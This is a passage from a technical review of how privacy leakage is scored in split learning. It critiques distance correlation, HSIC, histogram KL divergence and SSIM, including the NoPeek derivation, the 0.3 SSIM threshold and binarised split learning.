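The within-signal score measures how closely one curve resembles another, much like looking at a plot of the channel. It can therefore miss leakage when the signal is reversibly scrambled, and it can indicate leakage from a curve unrelated to the patient. The between-sample score handles both cases correctly, but it measures leakage for a batch rather than for an individual patient. A batch of one has no distances to compare, so the formula returns 0 whatever the client sends.

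This matters because a client often sends single inputs after training. Khan and Michalas report that MALM, a defence that lowers the correlation between smashed data and raw data, protects much less when the client runs inference on individual samples.

### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

Machine learning researchers often measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It follows the same recipe, but starts from a table of similarities instead of distances. The function that scores the similarity of two items is called a kernel. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that V² = 4 · HSIC if the kernel is

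k(x, x′) = ½ ( |x − x₀| + |x′ − x₀| − |x − x′| )

where x₀ is any fixed point. Double centring removes the first two terms, because each of them depends on only one of the two items. This leaves −½ times the distance in each table, and multiplying the two halves gives the factor of 4. In the three-point example, HSIC is 2/81 and V² is 8/81.

Distance covariance is therefore HSIC with one particular kernel, and other kernels detect other patterns. Sejdinovic and colleagues raised the distances to different powers and tested which best detected dependence. When the dependence followed a fine wave pattern, powers below 1 worked better than ordinary distances. They concluded that ordinary distances are a reasonable default, but not the most sensitive choice on either of their two independence benchmarks.

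*NoPeek* presents distance correlation's lack of tuning parameters as an advantage over HSIC, which requires a choice of kernel. But users of distance correlation have already made that choice by fixing the power of the distances at 1.

Székely and colleagues showed that R = 0 implies independence when distances are raised to a power between 0 and 2, but not when they are squared. For single-number variables, R with squared distances is the absolute value of ordinary correlation. In the three-point example, squaring changes the distances in x from 1, 1 and 2 to 1, 1 and 4 and leaves those in z unchanged. R falls from 0.56 to 0, although x still determines z.

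### Does lowering distance covariance lower KL divergence?

Vepakomma and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how easily someone could invert the smashed data. They then tried to show that minimising distance covariance minimises the product D(X‖Z) · D(Z‖X), but most parts of their argument fail.

**The trace formula.** They begin with

V² = Tr(XᵀXZᵀZ) = n² Tr( Cov(X) · Cov(Z) )

where the trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, X and Z hold the centred data, and Cov is a covariance matrix. They take this from Vepakomma, Tonde and Elgammal (2016), in *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction via Distance Correlation Maximization*, who used squared distances and called the result distance correlation "for simplicity". For squared distances and one sample per row, a correct version is

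V² = (4/n²) Tr(XXᵀZZᵀ)

This equals four times the sum of the squared covariances between each input number and each activation. It is zero whenever no activation has a linear relationship with any input number, even if there are strong non-linear relationships.

The version with Cov(X) · Cov(Z) also ignores which activations belong to which image, because Cov(X) only describes how pixels vary together and Cov(Z) how activations vary together. Shuffling the smashed data among the patients would leave the trace unchanged, although it would destroy the dependence that the trace should measure. In the three-point example, this trace is 4/3 for any ordering of z, while the correct trace is 0. The derivation later uses Tr(XXᵀZZᵀ), which has the right order for one sample per row.

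**The inequality.** They next state, citing the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, that

Tr( Cov(X) · Cov(Z) ) ≥ det(Cov(Z, X)) · det(Cov(X, Z))

Here Cov(X, Z) is the cross-covariance matrix, which lists the covariance of each pixel with each activation, and det is the determinant. The inequality between means compares the trace divided by d with the d-th root of a determinant, where d is the number of dimensions. Without the root, the statement is false. For example, if x and z are identical and consist of two independent numbers, each with variance 3, the left side is 18 and the right side is 81.

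With the root restored and the correct trace on the left, pushing the trace to zero does push the determinants to zero. But this achieves little, because the determinants are often zero already. A batch of 32 handwritten digits with 784 pixels each has too few images for the matrix to have full rank, so its determinant is zero before any training.

They then equate det(Cov(Z, X)) with the cross-entropy H(X, Z), which for discrete distributions is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. The formula they use afterwards, D(X‖Z) = H(X, Z) − H(X), is correct for actual cross-entropies. But cross-entropy depends only on how often each value occurs in X and in Z, while cross-covariance depends on how the values pair up. Shuffling the smashed data among patients brings the cross-covariances close to zero without changing the cross-entropy.

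Using a determinant as an entropy can also produce a negative KL divergence, which is impossible. Suppose x is 1 or −1 equally often and the client sends z = −x. Both have the same distribution, so the true KL divergence is 0. But the determinant of the cross-covariance is −1, and the derivation later uses the determinant of XᵀX, which is positive, as the entropy of X. Subtracting that from −1 gives a negative number.

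The argument treats images and activations as points in the same space, as KL divergence requires. But in the ResNet-18 example, an image has 3,072 numbers and its smashed data have 4,096, so the KL divergence between them is undefined until you convert both to a common form, such as histograms or class probabilities.

Even a valid proof would not have supported the defence, because a small D(X‖Z) means that the smashed data have nearly the same distribution as the raw images, which researchers usually interpret as more leakage. If the smashed data were an exact copy of the images, both KL divergences would be zero. In a second part of the derivation, on the difference between the two divergences, Vepakomma and colleagues propose also minimising ‖X − Z‖, the distance between the smashed data and the raw input. This would pull the smashed data towards the images that the client wants to hide.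 The training loss they describe doesn't include this term and combines the logarithm of the distance correlation with the ordinary classification loss.

If x and z are jointly Gaussian and every covariance between them is zero, their mutual information is also zero. But ordinary network layers are non-linear, and their inputs and outputs are not jointly Gaussian. In the three-point example, the covariance is zero but the mutual information is 0.64 nats if the three inputs are equally likely.

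Distance correlation may still be a good leak loss, but because this derivation fails, the evidence for it has to come from experiments with attacks, such as those in *NoPeek*.

### The formula and the code in *NoPeek*

The 2020 paper by Vepakomma and colleagues dropped KL divergence as the measure of leakage and used distance correlation itself. Its appendix gives a formula and source code that compute different quantities. The formula is the trace expression from the 2016 paper, and the gradient that follows it contains the squared distances ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖². The code takes the square root of each squared distance before centring and returns R, not R², so it follows the definition by Székely and colleagues. For the three-point example, the formula gives 0 and the code gives 0.56.

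Vepakomma and colleagues trained with automatic differentiation, which computes gradients from the code, so the formula's gradient probably played no part in the main training. An optional earlier stage does use squared distances. In it, the client repeatedly transforms its data before sending anything, to lower the data's distance correlation with the raw input while keeping its distance correlation with the labels. This stage uses the 2016 expressions, so it removes only linear dependence. A leak loss implemented from the formula would have the same limitation, and training could bring it to zero while the smashed data still determined the input through a non-linear relationship.

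On large images, the code may behave more like the formula than the three-point example suggests. In a space with thousands of dimensions, all pairs of random points tend to be about the same distance apart. When all distances lie close to one typical value, the square root is nearly linear over their range, so after centring, ordinary distances give nearly the same result as squared ones. Zhu, Yao and colleagues proved that when the data have many dimensions and the sample is small, the sample distance covariance is approximately a sum of squared covariances, so it detects only linear dependence.

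The proof assumes that the dimensions do not depend on each other too strongly. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the result may apply only partly to photographs and scans. An evaluator can check this by computing the score with both ordinary and squared distances on the same batch. If the two scores agree, they may be measuring little more than linear dependence.

As a remedy, Zhu, Yao and colleagues proposed computing a separate distance covariance for each pair of dimensions and adding them up. In their simulations, this detected non-linear relationships that the joint version missed. For an image of 3,072 numbers and smashed data of 4,096, it would require about 12.6 million distance covariances per batch.

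## What does structural similarity tell you, and does it match what people recognise?

The structural similarity index (SSIM) scores each image separately, whereas distance correlation between samples needs a batch. SSIM suits comparison after an attack, when the evaluator has an original and a reconstruction of the same size. If the evaluator instead compares the original directly with the activations, the score depends partly on how the activations were turned into an image.

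Even for reconstructions, SSIM only roughly tracks what people can recognise. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, asked people whether they could recognise reconstructed images. When they used SSIM to decide which of two models leaked more, the result contradicted the human judgements for about a quarter to a third of the pairs. Little evidence supports the common rule that an SSIM below 0.3 means privacy.

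### The formula

Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli introduced SSIM in *Image quality assessment* (2004). They wanted to score the damage that processes such as compression do to a photograph, and to match human opinion better than pixel error does. Their formula compares a small patch of the original with the same patch of the other image:

SSIM = brightness × contrast × pattern

brightness = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

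contrast = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

pattern = (cov + C₂/2) / (σσ′ + C₂/2)

Here μ and μ′ are the average pixel values of the two patches, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and cov is their covariance. The brightness term is 1 when the averages are equal, and the contrast term is 1 when the standard deviations are equal. The pattern term is almost the same as the ordinary correlation between the pixels of the two patches, so it ranges from about −1 to 1.

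The constants C₁ = (0.01L)² and C₂ = (0.03L)² keep the fractions stable when a patch is nearly black or nearly flat. L is the range of possible pixel values, which is 255 for 8-bit images and 1 for images scaled to between 0 and 1.

Each patch is a window of 11 by 11 pixels, in which pixels near the centre count more. The window slides across the image one pixel at a time, and the final score is the average over all positions.

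SSIM can differ between two distortions that have the same pixel error. For example, an image patch on the 0–255 scale might have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Adding 20 to every pixel gives a mean squared error of 400, and so does adding random noise with a standard deviation of 20. SSIM is 0.98 for the brightened patch and about 0.39 for the noisy one. This matches how they look, because the pattern is still clear in the brightened patch but hidden by the noise in the other.

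### A dimmed copy scores almost zero

If we multiply every pixel of an image by 0.1 and ignore the constants, the brightness term is 2 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.2, and so is the contrast term. The pattern term is still exactly 1, because the pixels rise and fall together. The product is about 0.04, although anyone could restore the image by multiplying it by 10.

The constants change this a little. A patch with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 50 scores 0.043, while a much flatter patch with a standard deviation of 5 scores 0.15.

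Activations have no standard scale, unlike the brightness values in a photograph. If a client divided all its smashed data by 10 and the server multiplied its first layer's weights by 10, the network's predictions would stay the same. But the SSIM of a channel that was an exact copy of the image would drop from 1 to about 0.04, even though the server would have lost no information. Distance correlation would not change. A client that used SSIM as a leak loss could therefore lower it partly by shrinking its activations.

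Evaluators can avoid this by stretching each channel to the image's range, so that its lowest activation becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, but the score then depends on those extremes. If one activation is ten times larger than all the others, the stretch squeezes the rest into the bottom tenth of the range, and the channel is again about ten times too dark. Stretching an almost constant channel has the opposite effect, turning its tiny variations into full contrast.

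### The assumed value range

The evaluator also has to give the formula the right L. For example, a patch that is half black and half white scores about −1 against its photographic negative when pixels range from 0 to 1 and L = 1. If the software assumes L = 255 for the same pixels, the formula's constants are far larger than its other terms and the score is 0.98, which would make the negative look like a near-perfect copy.

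Some software scales pixels from −1 to 1, which can reverse the sign of the structural similarity score. Suppose a dark patch has an average brightness of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, so its negative averages 0.75. Ignoring the constants, the brightness term is 0.6 and the pattern term is −1, which gives a score of −0.6. On the −1 to 1 scale, the averages are −0.5 and 0.5. The brightness term is then also −1, so the score is +1.

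Cihangiroglu and colleagues seem to have met this problem when they tested their LightSplit defence against FORA, an attack that trains its decoder on a stand-in for the client's network. Some reconstructions had a negative SSIM, even with no defence. They attributed this to the average pixel value drifting from about 115 in the originals to about 130 in the reconstructions. On the 0–255 scale, that drift would only lower the brightness term to 0.99. It can make the term negative if the pixels are centred on zero, because 115 and 130 then fall on opposite sides of zero. The researchers judged SSIM unreliable for this decoder and instead reported LPIPS, which compares the features a pretrained network computes from each image.

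Negative scores also complicate the usual reading that a lower SSIM means less leakage. The negative of the half-black, half-white patch reveals everything but scores about −1 against the original, lower than a blank grey image, which reveals nothing and scores about 0.

### Fitting a feature map to an image

In the ResNet-18 example, the image is 32 by 32 pixels and each channel is 8 by 8, so the evaluator must resize one of them before computing SSIM. The standard 11 by 11 window doesn't fit inside a channel of that size.

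If the evaluator enlarges the channel fourfold, each window covers fewer than three activations in each direction. The enlarged channel lacks fine texture such as hair, so the pattern term is low wherever the photograph has it. One channel's score is also a poor measure of what all the channels reveal together. Suppose a client cuts each colour image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and sends all the top-left pixels as one channel, the pixels to their right as the next, and so on. With three colours, this makes 48 channels of 8 by 8, which together contain every pixel. Each channel alone is a coarse thumbnail with a mediocre score, yet the server can recover the exact image by putting the pixels back in place.

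If the evaluator shrinks the image instead, the fine texture disappears from both sides of the comparison, and the score will usually rise. So two evaluators could report quite different scores for the same smashed data.

Small shifts also affect the score, and pooling or resizing can easily introduce them. If an image consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel produces its exact negative and a score of about −1, although a person would see the same stripes.

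### How well SSIM matches human judgement

Comparing the reconstructed image with the original after an attack avoids the resizing problem. Sun and colleagues tested whether SSIM then agrees with people, using images reconstructed from gradients rather than smashed data. In this kind of attack, the attacker takes the gradient that a model computes on a private image and searches for an image that produces a similar gradient. The result may have different flaws from an image that a decoder builds from activations, so the findings apply only partly to split learning.

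They used five image sets. CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and Imagenette show everyday objects, CelebA shows faces, and Stanford Dogs shows dog breeds. For each set they attacked 14 classifiers, which differed in architecture or training. People then annotated 600 reconstructions per classifier for CIFAR-100, 700 for Caltech-101 and 100 for each of the others.

For objects, annotators chose a class from a shortlist or answered "none". On CIFAR-100, the shortlist had 20 of the 100 classes, including the correct one. An image counted as leaked if they gave its reconstruction the same class as the original. For faces and dogs, they saw the original and the reconstruction together and judged whether both showed the same person or breed. Some pairs were deliberately mismatched to discourage annotators from always saying yes. Five people judged each image, and the majority answer was used.

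Sun and colleagues then ranked the 14 classifiers by how often people recognised the reconstructions, and again by each automatic score. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. A tau of 1 means the same order, and 0 means the rankings agree on only half the pairs. The table gives absolute values because a low LPIPS or SemSim means a close match. SemSim is their own measure, which they trained on the annotations.

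| Image set | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

On CIFAR-100, SSIM matched human judgement on about 59 of the 91 possible pairs of the fourteen models, and SemSim on 78. On four of the five datasets, SSIM did worse than PSNR, which measures only pixel error in decibels, even though Wang and colleagues designed SSIM to match human opinion better.

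The gaps between SSIM and PSNR are mostly too small to mean much. With 14 models, two unrelated rankings would often produce a tau of 0.2 in either direction by chance, so SSIM's 0.29 on CIFAR-100 is not clearly better than no agreement. The weak agreement wasn't specific to one attack, since three other gradient attacks on CIFAR-100 gave between 0.29 and 0.35. SemSim's lead is more convincing because it came first on all five datasets.

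Sun and colleagues give an example of two reconstructions of the same photograph. The first was better by SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS, but annotators could recognise only the second. They say such cases arise because these scores compare pixels or small patches and do not account for what the picture shows. A person can still recognise a chair that has moved a little or changed colour.

Averaging over images also affects how well a metric matches the human ranking. Mean squared error and PSNR rank any two images in the same order, because PSNR is a logarithmic function of mean squared error. On Stanford Dogs, however, their tau with the human ranking was 0.27 and 0.35 respectively. Averaging squared errors gives most weight to the worst reconstructions, while averaging decibels gives more weight to the best ones, which are the ones that leak.

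### SemSim

SemSim compares images by their features, the numbers that a neural network computes from each picture. Sun and colleagues trained the network on triplets made of an original image, a reconstruction that people recognised and one that they didn't. For each triplet the loss is

max( d(original, recognised) − d(original, unrecognised) + 1, 0 )

where d is the distance between the features of two images. If the recognised reconstruction lies at a distance of 0.5 and the unrecognised one at 1.2, the loss is 0.3, and training pushes them further apart. The loss reaches zero when the unrecognised one is at least 1 further away. To score a new reconstruction, the evaluator computes its distance from the original, and a small distance means high leakage.

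Each result in the table comes from a version of SemSim trained on the other four image sets, so it was scoring a kind of image it hadn't been trained on. Even with only 50 training samples, each with 14 reconstructions, SemSim did better than PSNR on CIFAR-100.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that SemSim needs human annotations and may perform worse on images very unlike its training data. Hospital scans would be one such case, and ordinary annotators couldn't label them reliably. People found even the dog breeds difficult, which may explain SemSim's lower tau on that dataset.

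The annotations also define leakage narrowly, as whether people can recognise what a reconstruction shows. A blurred chair counts as leaked if people can tell it is a chair, even if they can't tell whose room it is in. A reconstruction that nobody can recognise counts as safe, although it might still show someone's skin colour. A SemSim value has no meaning on its own, because a network trained on different labels would give the same pair of images a different distance.

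A classifier can sometimes replace the annotators. Sun and colleagues measured how often two CIFAR-100 classifiers recognised the reconstructions. The classifier with 82% accuracy on normal images had a tau of 0.70 with human judgement, almost equal to SemSim's, while the one with 65% accuracy had a tau of 0.50. But this only works when the classifier has been trained on the right categories, and it can also exaggerate leakage. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows images that look like random noise, yet a classifier assigns them to a class with over 90% confidence.

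### SSIM and pixel error on poor reconstructions

Wen and colleagues compared ten attacks that try to recover a model's training images from the finished model or its updates. These attacks don't start from smashed data either, and their output doesn't come paired with originals, so the researchers matched each reconstruction with the most similar training image of the same class. They also measured coverage, the share of training images that were the closest match for at least one reconstruction.

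Coverage depended heavily on the similarity score when the reconstructions were poor. In one attack on a model trained on 20,000 CelebA faces, the reconstructions matched about 4,900 different faces (24% coverage) when scored with SSIM and about 110 (0.57%) when scored with PSNR. The average SSIM was only 0.047, so probably none of the matches was close and the SSIM matches were almost random.

Wen and colleagues found that the correlation of SSIM with PSNR and mean squared error rose from 0.429 to 0.993 when they left out the low-quality reconstructions. This result comes from their analysis of coverage, so it shows that, without those reconstructions, the scores agree on how much of the training set an attack reaches, but not that they agree on the quality of each picture.

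The scores also conflicted with GPT-4o's judgements of the images. Wen and colleagues asked the OpenAI model which of six reconstructions looked most like a given face, repeating the question five times for each of 1,000 faces. Each reconstruction came from a model trained on a different number of images. For an attack called PLGMI, the reconstruction from the smallest training set won the majority vote for 325 faces, and the one from the largest set won it for 68. But average SSIM was higher for the largest set (0.161) than for the smallest (0.110).

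Part of that rise occurs simply because a larger training set has more images to match. The preference also came from GPT-4o rather than from people, although two other models, InternVL 2.5 and Claude 3.7, showed a broadly similar preference on a variant of the attack. Wen and colleagues conclude that the numerical scores are reliable when attacks differ greatly in quality but often fail to match human perception when the differences are subtle.

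### Why evaluators still use SSIM

SSIM takes almost no compute and needs no annotations. It has a fixed upper limit of 1, which only identical images reach, whereas PSNR has no upper limit and SemSim distances have no natural scale. Two teams that use the same window and value range will get the same SSIM for the same pair of images, so readers can compare results across papers that use the same image set and attack.

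A high SSIM for a detailed reconstruction is strong evidence of leakage, because two detailed images are very unlikely to match in brightness, contrast and pattern across many windows by coincidence. A low score can mean that the attack recovered nothing, or that it recovered a recognisable picture with its position or brightness changed. SSIM therefore works better alongside a test of whether the reconstruction reveals what the defender wants to hide.

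### The 0.3 threshold

*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a model's owner assess a dataset before buying it. The data owner runs the middle layers of the model and sends the activations to the model owner, who is then in much the same position as the server in split learning. Wong and colleagues check a cut by training a decoder on the activations, and consider the cut private if the reconstructions have a mean SSIM below 0.3.

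They justify this by saying that such images are visually unrecognisable and that 0.3 falls in the "very poor" range in studies of human opinion. For the second point they cite two 2018 papers, whose titles concern the jamming of radar images and tolerable errors in video, neither of which is close to recognising a person in a reconstructed photograph.

They adopted the threshold for comparability with *C2PI* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which aims to speed up encrypted inference by encrypting only the first layers of a network. The method starts at the last layer and works backwards, attacking each layer in turn until the average SSIM of the reconstructions reaches 0.3. All layers after that point are candidates for running unencrypted. Zhang, Chen and colleagues call 0.3 the usual value, citing an earlier paper on reconstruction attacks, but users can change it. They also report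 results for 0.2.

They illustrate the threshold with a single CIFAR-10 photograph, rebuilt from each layer of a network called VGG16. After layer 10, the rebuilt image's SSIM fell below 0.3, and they judged the picture difficult to identify. One photograph can't show where recognition stops for faces, documents or scans, and the low agreement between SSIM and human annotators suggests that no single threshold would work for all of them.

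Results from Wen and colleagues suggest that the 0.3 threshold may be wrong in both directions. On the model trained on 20,000 faces, an attack called DeepDream produced poor reconstructions with an average SSIM of 0.346, which the threshold would flag as leaks. The three attacks with the best-looking faces averaged 0.16 to 0.17, so the threshold would pass their reconstructions as private. Those low scores may be partly deserved, because a realistic face need not be the face of anyone in the training set.

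Whether a layer passes also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that their weakest attack began to fail just after layer 7 and their strongest only at layer 9. On CIFAR-100, the strongest attack began to fail only at layer 10. A defender who tested with the weakest attack would have exposed layers that the strongest could still invert to an SSIM above 0.3.

The threshold applies to the mean SSIM, which can hide the people worst affected. If an attack rebuilt a tenth of the images with an SSIM of 0.9 and the rest with 0.2, the mean would be 0.27 and the cut would count as private.

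Finally, a perfectly clear image can have a structural similarity below 0.3. Without the constants in the formula, a copy at slightly less than 30% of the original brightness falls below that threshold. Decoders trained to minimise pixel error usually get the brightness about right, so this is a bigger risk when an evaluator applies the threshold to raw activations.

### Dark backgrounds

SSIM can also make a failed attack look successful. When both windows are completely black, only the constants remain in the formula, so every term is 1. If 60% of the windows in a brain scan contain only black background, an attacker who recovered nothing and guessed an all-black image would score 1 in those windows and almost 0 in the rest. The average would be about 0.6, twice the 0.3 threshold.

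Cihangiroglu and colleagues avoided scoring the whole image when they tested LightSplit on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), because both have black backgrounds. They counted a pixel as foreground if its original value was above 0.1. They computed mean squared error and PSNR over the foreground pixels alone, and SSIM and LPIPS over the smallest rectangle containing all of them. One set of attacks on LightSplit produced uniformly black reconstructions, for which a whole-image score would be most misleading.

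If only the foreground is scored, an all-white image would have a small error on a handwritten digit, because the strokes are mostly close to white and the black background doesn't count. Computing SSIM over the rectangle largely avoids this, since the rectangle includes the black pixels between and around the strokes. But the rectangle around a thin diagonal stroke is still mostly black, so some of the problem it was meant to remove remains. Masked scores can't be compared with unmasked scores from other papers, so Cihangiroglu and colleagues also report whole-image scores.

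## Why can the three scores disagree about the same data?

The three scores can disagree because they respond to different properties of the data. Histogram KL divergence depends on how often each brightness value occurs. Distance correlation across a batch depends on the distances between the images. SSIM depends on whether the same pattern appears in the same place at about the same brightness. A client can change one of these properties while keeping the others. None of the three scores shows whether someone can recover the image.

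### Five transformations

Suppose a client sends a transformed copy of each image as its smashed data. Pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A typical image has 70% of its pixels in the darkest of four brightness bins and 10% in each of the others, like the four-bin image whose negative scored 1.17 nats. To simplify SSIM, suppose also that every window has this same mix of brightnesses, with an average of about 0.28 and a standard deviation of about 0.25. For KL divergence, the image is P.

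| What the client sends | Histogram KL divergence | Distance correlation (R) | SSIM | Can the server recover the image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photographic negative | 1.17 | 1 | −0.65 | Yes, by inverting it |
| The pixels in one fixed secret order | 0 | 1 | About 0 | Yes, with the order or enough matched pairs |
| The image dimmed tenfold | Infinite | 1 | 0.04 | Yes, by brightening it |
| An unrelated image from the same dataset | About 0.04 | Approaches 0 in a large batch | About 0 | No |
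| A scrambled code that puts all images equally far apart | Infinite | 0.31 for 256 images, lower for more | About 0 | Yes, with a lookup table |

A majority vote among the scores would not reliably detect leakage. Researchers usually take a high KL divergence, a low distance correlation and a low SSIM as signs of safety. If 1.17 counts as high, at least two of the three scores indicate safety for the negative, the dimmed copy and the scrambled code, even though the server can recover the image from each of them. The majority is correct only for the shuffled pixels and the unrelated image.

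### The negative, the shuffle and the dimmed copy

R is 1 for the negative, the shuffle and the dimmed copy because none of them changes the relative distances between images. R stays at 1 only if the client treats every pixel alike. If it dimmed the left half of each image tenfold and kept the right half unchanged, the server could still undo the change, but R would usually fall below 1 because the left half would contribute less to every distance. Székely and colleagues define a variant that first rescales the data by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix, so that no reversible linear transformation changes the score. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that matrix has an inverse only if the batch contains more than 3,072 images, far more than a training batch usually holds.

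The other two scores react differently to each transformation. For the negative, SSIM is −0.65, the product of a pattern term close to −1 and a brightness term of 0.66. As the image's average brightness approaches mid-grey, the brightness term approaches 1 and SSIM approaches −1, but the constants in the formula keep it from reaching −1. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) gives the lowest possible value of the pattern term as −0.9964, for two inverted checkerboards with squares one pixel wide.

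The negative of a hazy image gets a very different SSIM score. If a mid-grey window has a standard deviation of only 0.02, the constants in the SSIM formula outweigh the negative covariance and the score is 0.06. A flat mid-grey window is its own negative and scores 1. According to *DSSIM* (2022), if no pixel value is negative, SSIM can fall below 0 only when the covariance is negative. A strongly negative average therefore suggests that the reconstruction may be an inverted copy.

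The KL divergence between an image and its negative also depends on the image. An image with the proportions (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) has the same histogram as its negative, so the score is 0 instead of 1.17.

Shuffling an image's pixels leaves its histogram unchanged, so the KL divergence between the original and shuffled histograms is 0. SSIM compares the two images window by window, and because the pixels in matching windows are now unrelated, it falls close to 0.

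Tenfold dimming moves every pixel into the darkest bin and leaves the other three empty, so the KL divergence with the image as P is infinite. With the image as Q, it is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. A completely black picture gets the same scores as the dimmed copy, which still reveals everything, because their histograms are identical with these four bins. If the evaluator first stretches the dimmed copy back to the full range, the KL divergence becomes 0 and SSIM becomes 1.

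SSIM is especially sensitive to dimming because its brightness term exaggerates differences near black. *Understanding SSIM* compares a black image with a dark grey one (26 on the 0–255 scale) and reports a score of almost zero. Brightening the grey image, even to white, hardly lowers the score further.

### An unrelated image

The scores can disagree when each image is replaced by an unrelated one from the same dataset, because images from one dataset often have similar histograms. If the substitute's histogram has the proportions (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2), the KL divergence from the original is only 0.04 nats, which an evaluator would take for severe leakage. SSIM is about 0 because the patterns in the two images don't line up. The distance correlation R approaches 0 because the distance between two originals is unrelated to the distance between their substitutes.

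The client has to draw a new substitute at random each time. If it always replaced a given scan with the same other scan, the server could learn the replacements and use them to identify the original.

If the client takes the substitutes from its own private files, the server receives real scans that belong to other patients. The distance correlation R is still near 0, because it only measures the link between each input and what the client sent for it. Privacy can therefore be seriously breached when R is low, even though the server cannot recover the input in question.

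### A code that puts every image equally far apart

Suppose the client numbers its images and sends image k as a one-hot code, a black picture in which only pixel k is white. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels allows 1,024 such codes, and the distance between any two of them is √2, so similar images no longer have similar codes. But each image has its own code, so anyone with the numbered list can look up the original.

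We can calculate R exactly. After double-centring, the table of distances between n codes contains √2/n everywhere except on the diagonal, where the entries are −√2(n − 1)/n. Every pair of different images has the same entry, so the score can only reflect the fact that each image is at distance 0 from itself.

Zhang (2026), in *Categorical distance correlation under general encodings*, gives formulas for coded categories. For n equally common one-hot codes, they give V²(z, z) = 2(n − 1)/n². The distance covariance between images and codes works out as V²(x, z) = √2 · m/n, where m is the average of all the entries in the images' distance table. The √2 and the n cancel, which leaves

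R² = m / ( √(n − 1) · V(x, x) )

As the batch grows, m and V(x, x) approach fixed values while √(n − 1) keeps growing. R therefore falls roughly as the inverse fourth root of n, so halving it takes about 16 times as many images. For plain grey images with shades evenly spaced from black to white, R is 0.64 for 16 images, 0.31 for 256 and 0.22 for 1,024.

Photographs differ from one another in many ways, so the distances between them vary less. That makes m larger relative to V(x, x), so R starts higher and takes more images to fall. In the extreme case where the originals are equally far apart, R is 1 for any batch size.

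The server can recover an image from this code only if it has the matching entry in the list. One matched pair of image and code reveals only that image, whereas one matched pair of original and shuffled images gives clues about the new position of every pixel. Even without any pairs, the server can tell when a client sends the same image twice.

This example shows why no threshold for distance correlation can guarantee privacy. For any threshold above 0, a large enough set of images has a code that scores below the threshold, yet a lookup table can recover every image from that code exactly. Deng and colleagues likewise say that distance correlation is easy to compute but, unlike mutual information and Fisher information, gives no lower bound on an attacker's error.

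They also cite earlier experiments in which distance correlation tracked how well attacks recovered the input. Those results are consistent with the example, because an ordinary client layer doesn't scatter similar images the way a scrambled code does. Distance correlation may be more reliable for a network trained only on its task than for one trained to lower the score.

### Binarised split learning

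Pham and colleagues reported such a disagreement in a real network. Their defence forces the weights and activations of the client's layers to +1 or −1 and leaves the server's layers unchanged.

1. It replaces every weight with its sign and runs the convolution.
2. It normalises the results, which centres them near 0, and replaces each one with its sign.
3. It sends these signs to the server, with the labels.
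4. When the gradient comes back, it skips over the sign function, whose own gradient is zero almost everywhere. It passes the gradient on unchanged where the activation lay between −1 and 1 and sets it to zero elsewhere.
5. It updates a full-precision copy of the weights, which it keeps for the next round.

Pham and colleagues wanted the method to save computation as well as protect privacy. Sending one bit instead of a 32-bit number cuts traffic by a factor of 32, and the convolution ran up to 17.5 times faster on phones and laptops.

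The experiments used four image sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The client ran only the first convolutional layer. The leakage scores are averages over the channels. Each cell below lists the ordinary network's result first, then the binarised network's.

| Image set | Accuracy | KL divergence | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
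| MNIST | 99.2% → 99.2% | 1.5 → 3.7 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9% → 90.2% | 1.8 → 3.3 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| SVHN | 90.4% → 90.0% | 1.1 → 2.6 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.8% → 83.6% | 0.9 → 2.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

KL divergence rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.7, which Pham and colleagues interpret as less leakage, while SSIM didn't change. If they used histograms, this result follows from the definitions, because two-valued channels leave most bins empty but can keep the spatial pattern. For example, if a patch has pixels spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every pixel above 0.5 is replaced with 1 and every other pixel with 0, the SSIM between the original and the new patch is still 0.75, because bright areas stay bright and in the same place.

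The unchanged SSIM is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was already 0.1 or 0.2 for the ordinary network and had little room to fall. The paper gives these scores to one decimal place, so a drop from 0.14 to 0.06 would not have shown. Pham and colleagues take the equal scores to mean that both networks keep the structure of the image. Their plots of the channels support this better than the scores do, since part of the shape is visible for both networks.

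Neither score measures how much information the signs carry. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits. If the client's 64 filters each return a 32 by 32 grid of signs, the smashed data come to 65,536 bits, more than enough to hold the whole image. Some of those bits may be redundant, because binary filters are often identical. When Pham and colleagues retrained the network with smaller, 2 by 2 filters, 42 of the 64 were duplicates. A high KL divergence is no evidence either way about whether the remaining signs determine the image.

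### Training against one score

Pham and colleagues also trained non-binarised networks with a leak loss and compared them with two older defences. One, by Dong and colleagues, sets some activations to zero. The other replaces the activation function with a staircase of fixed steps.

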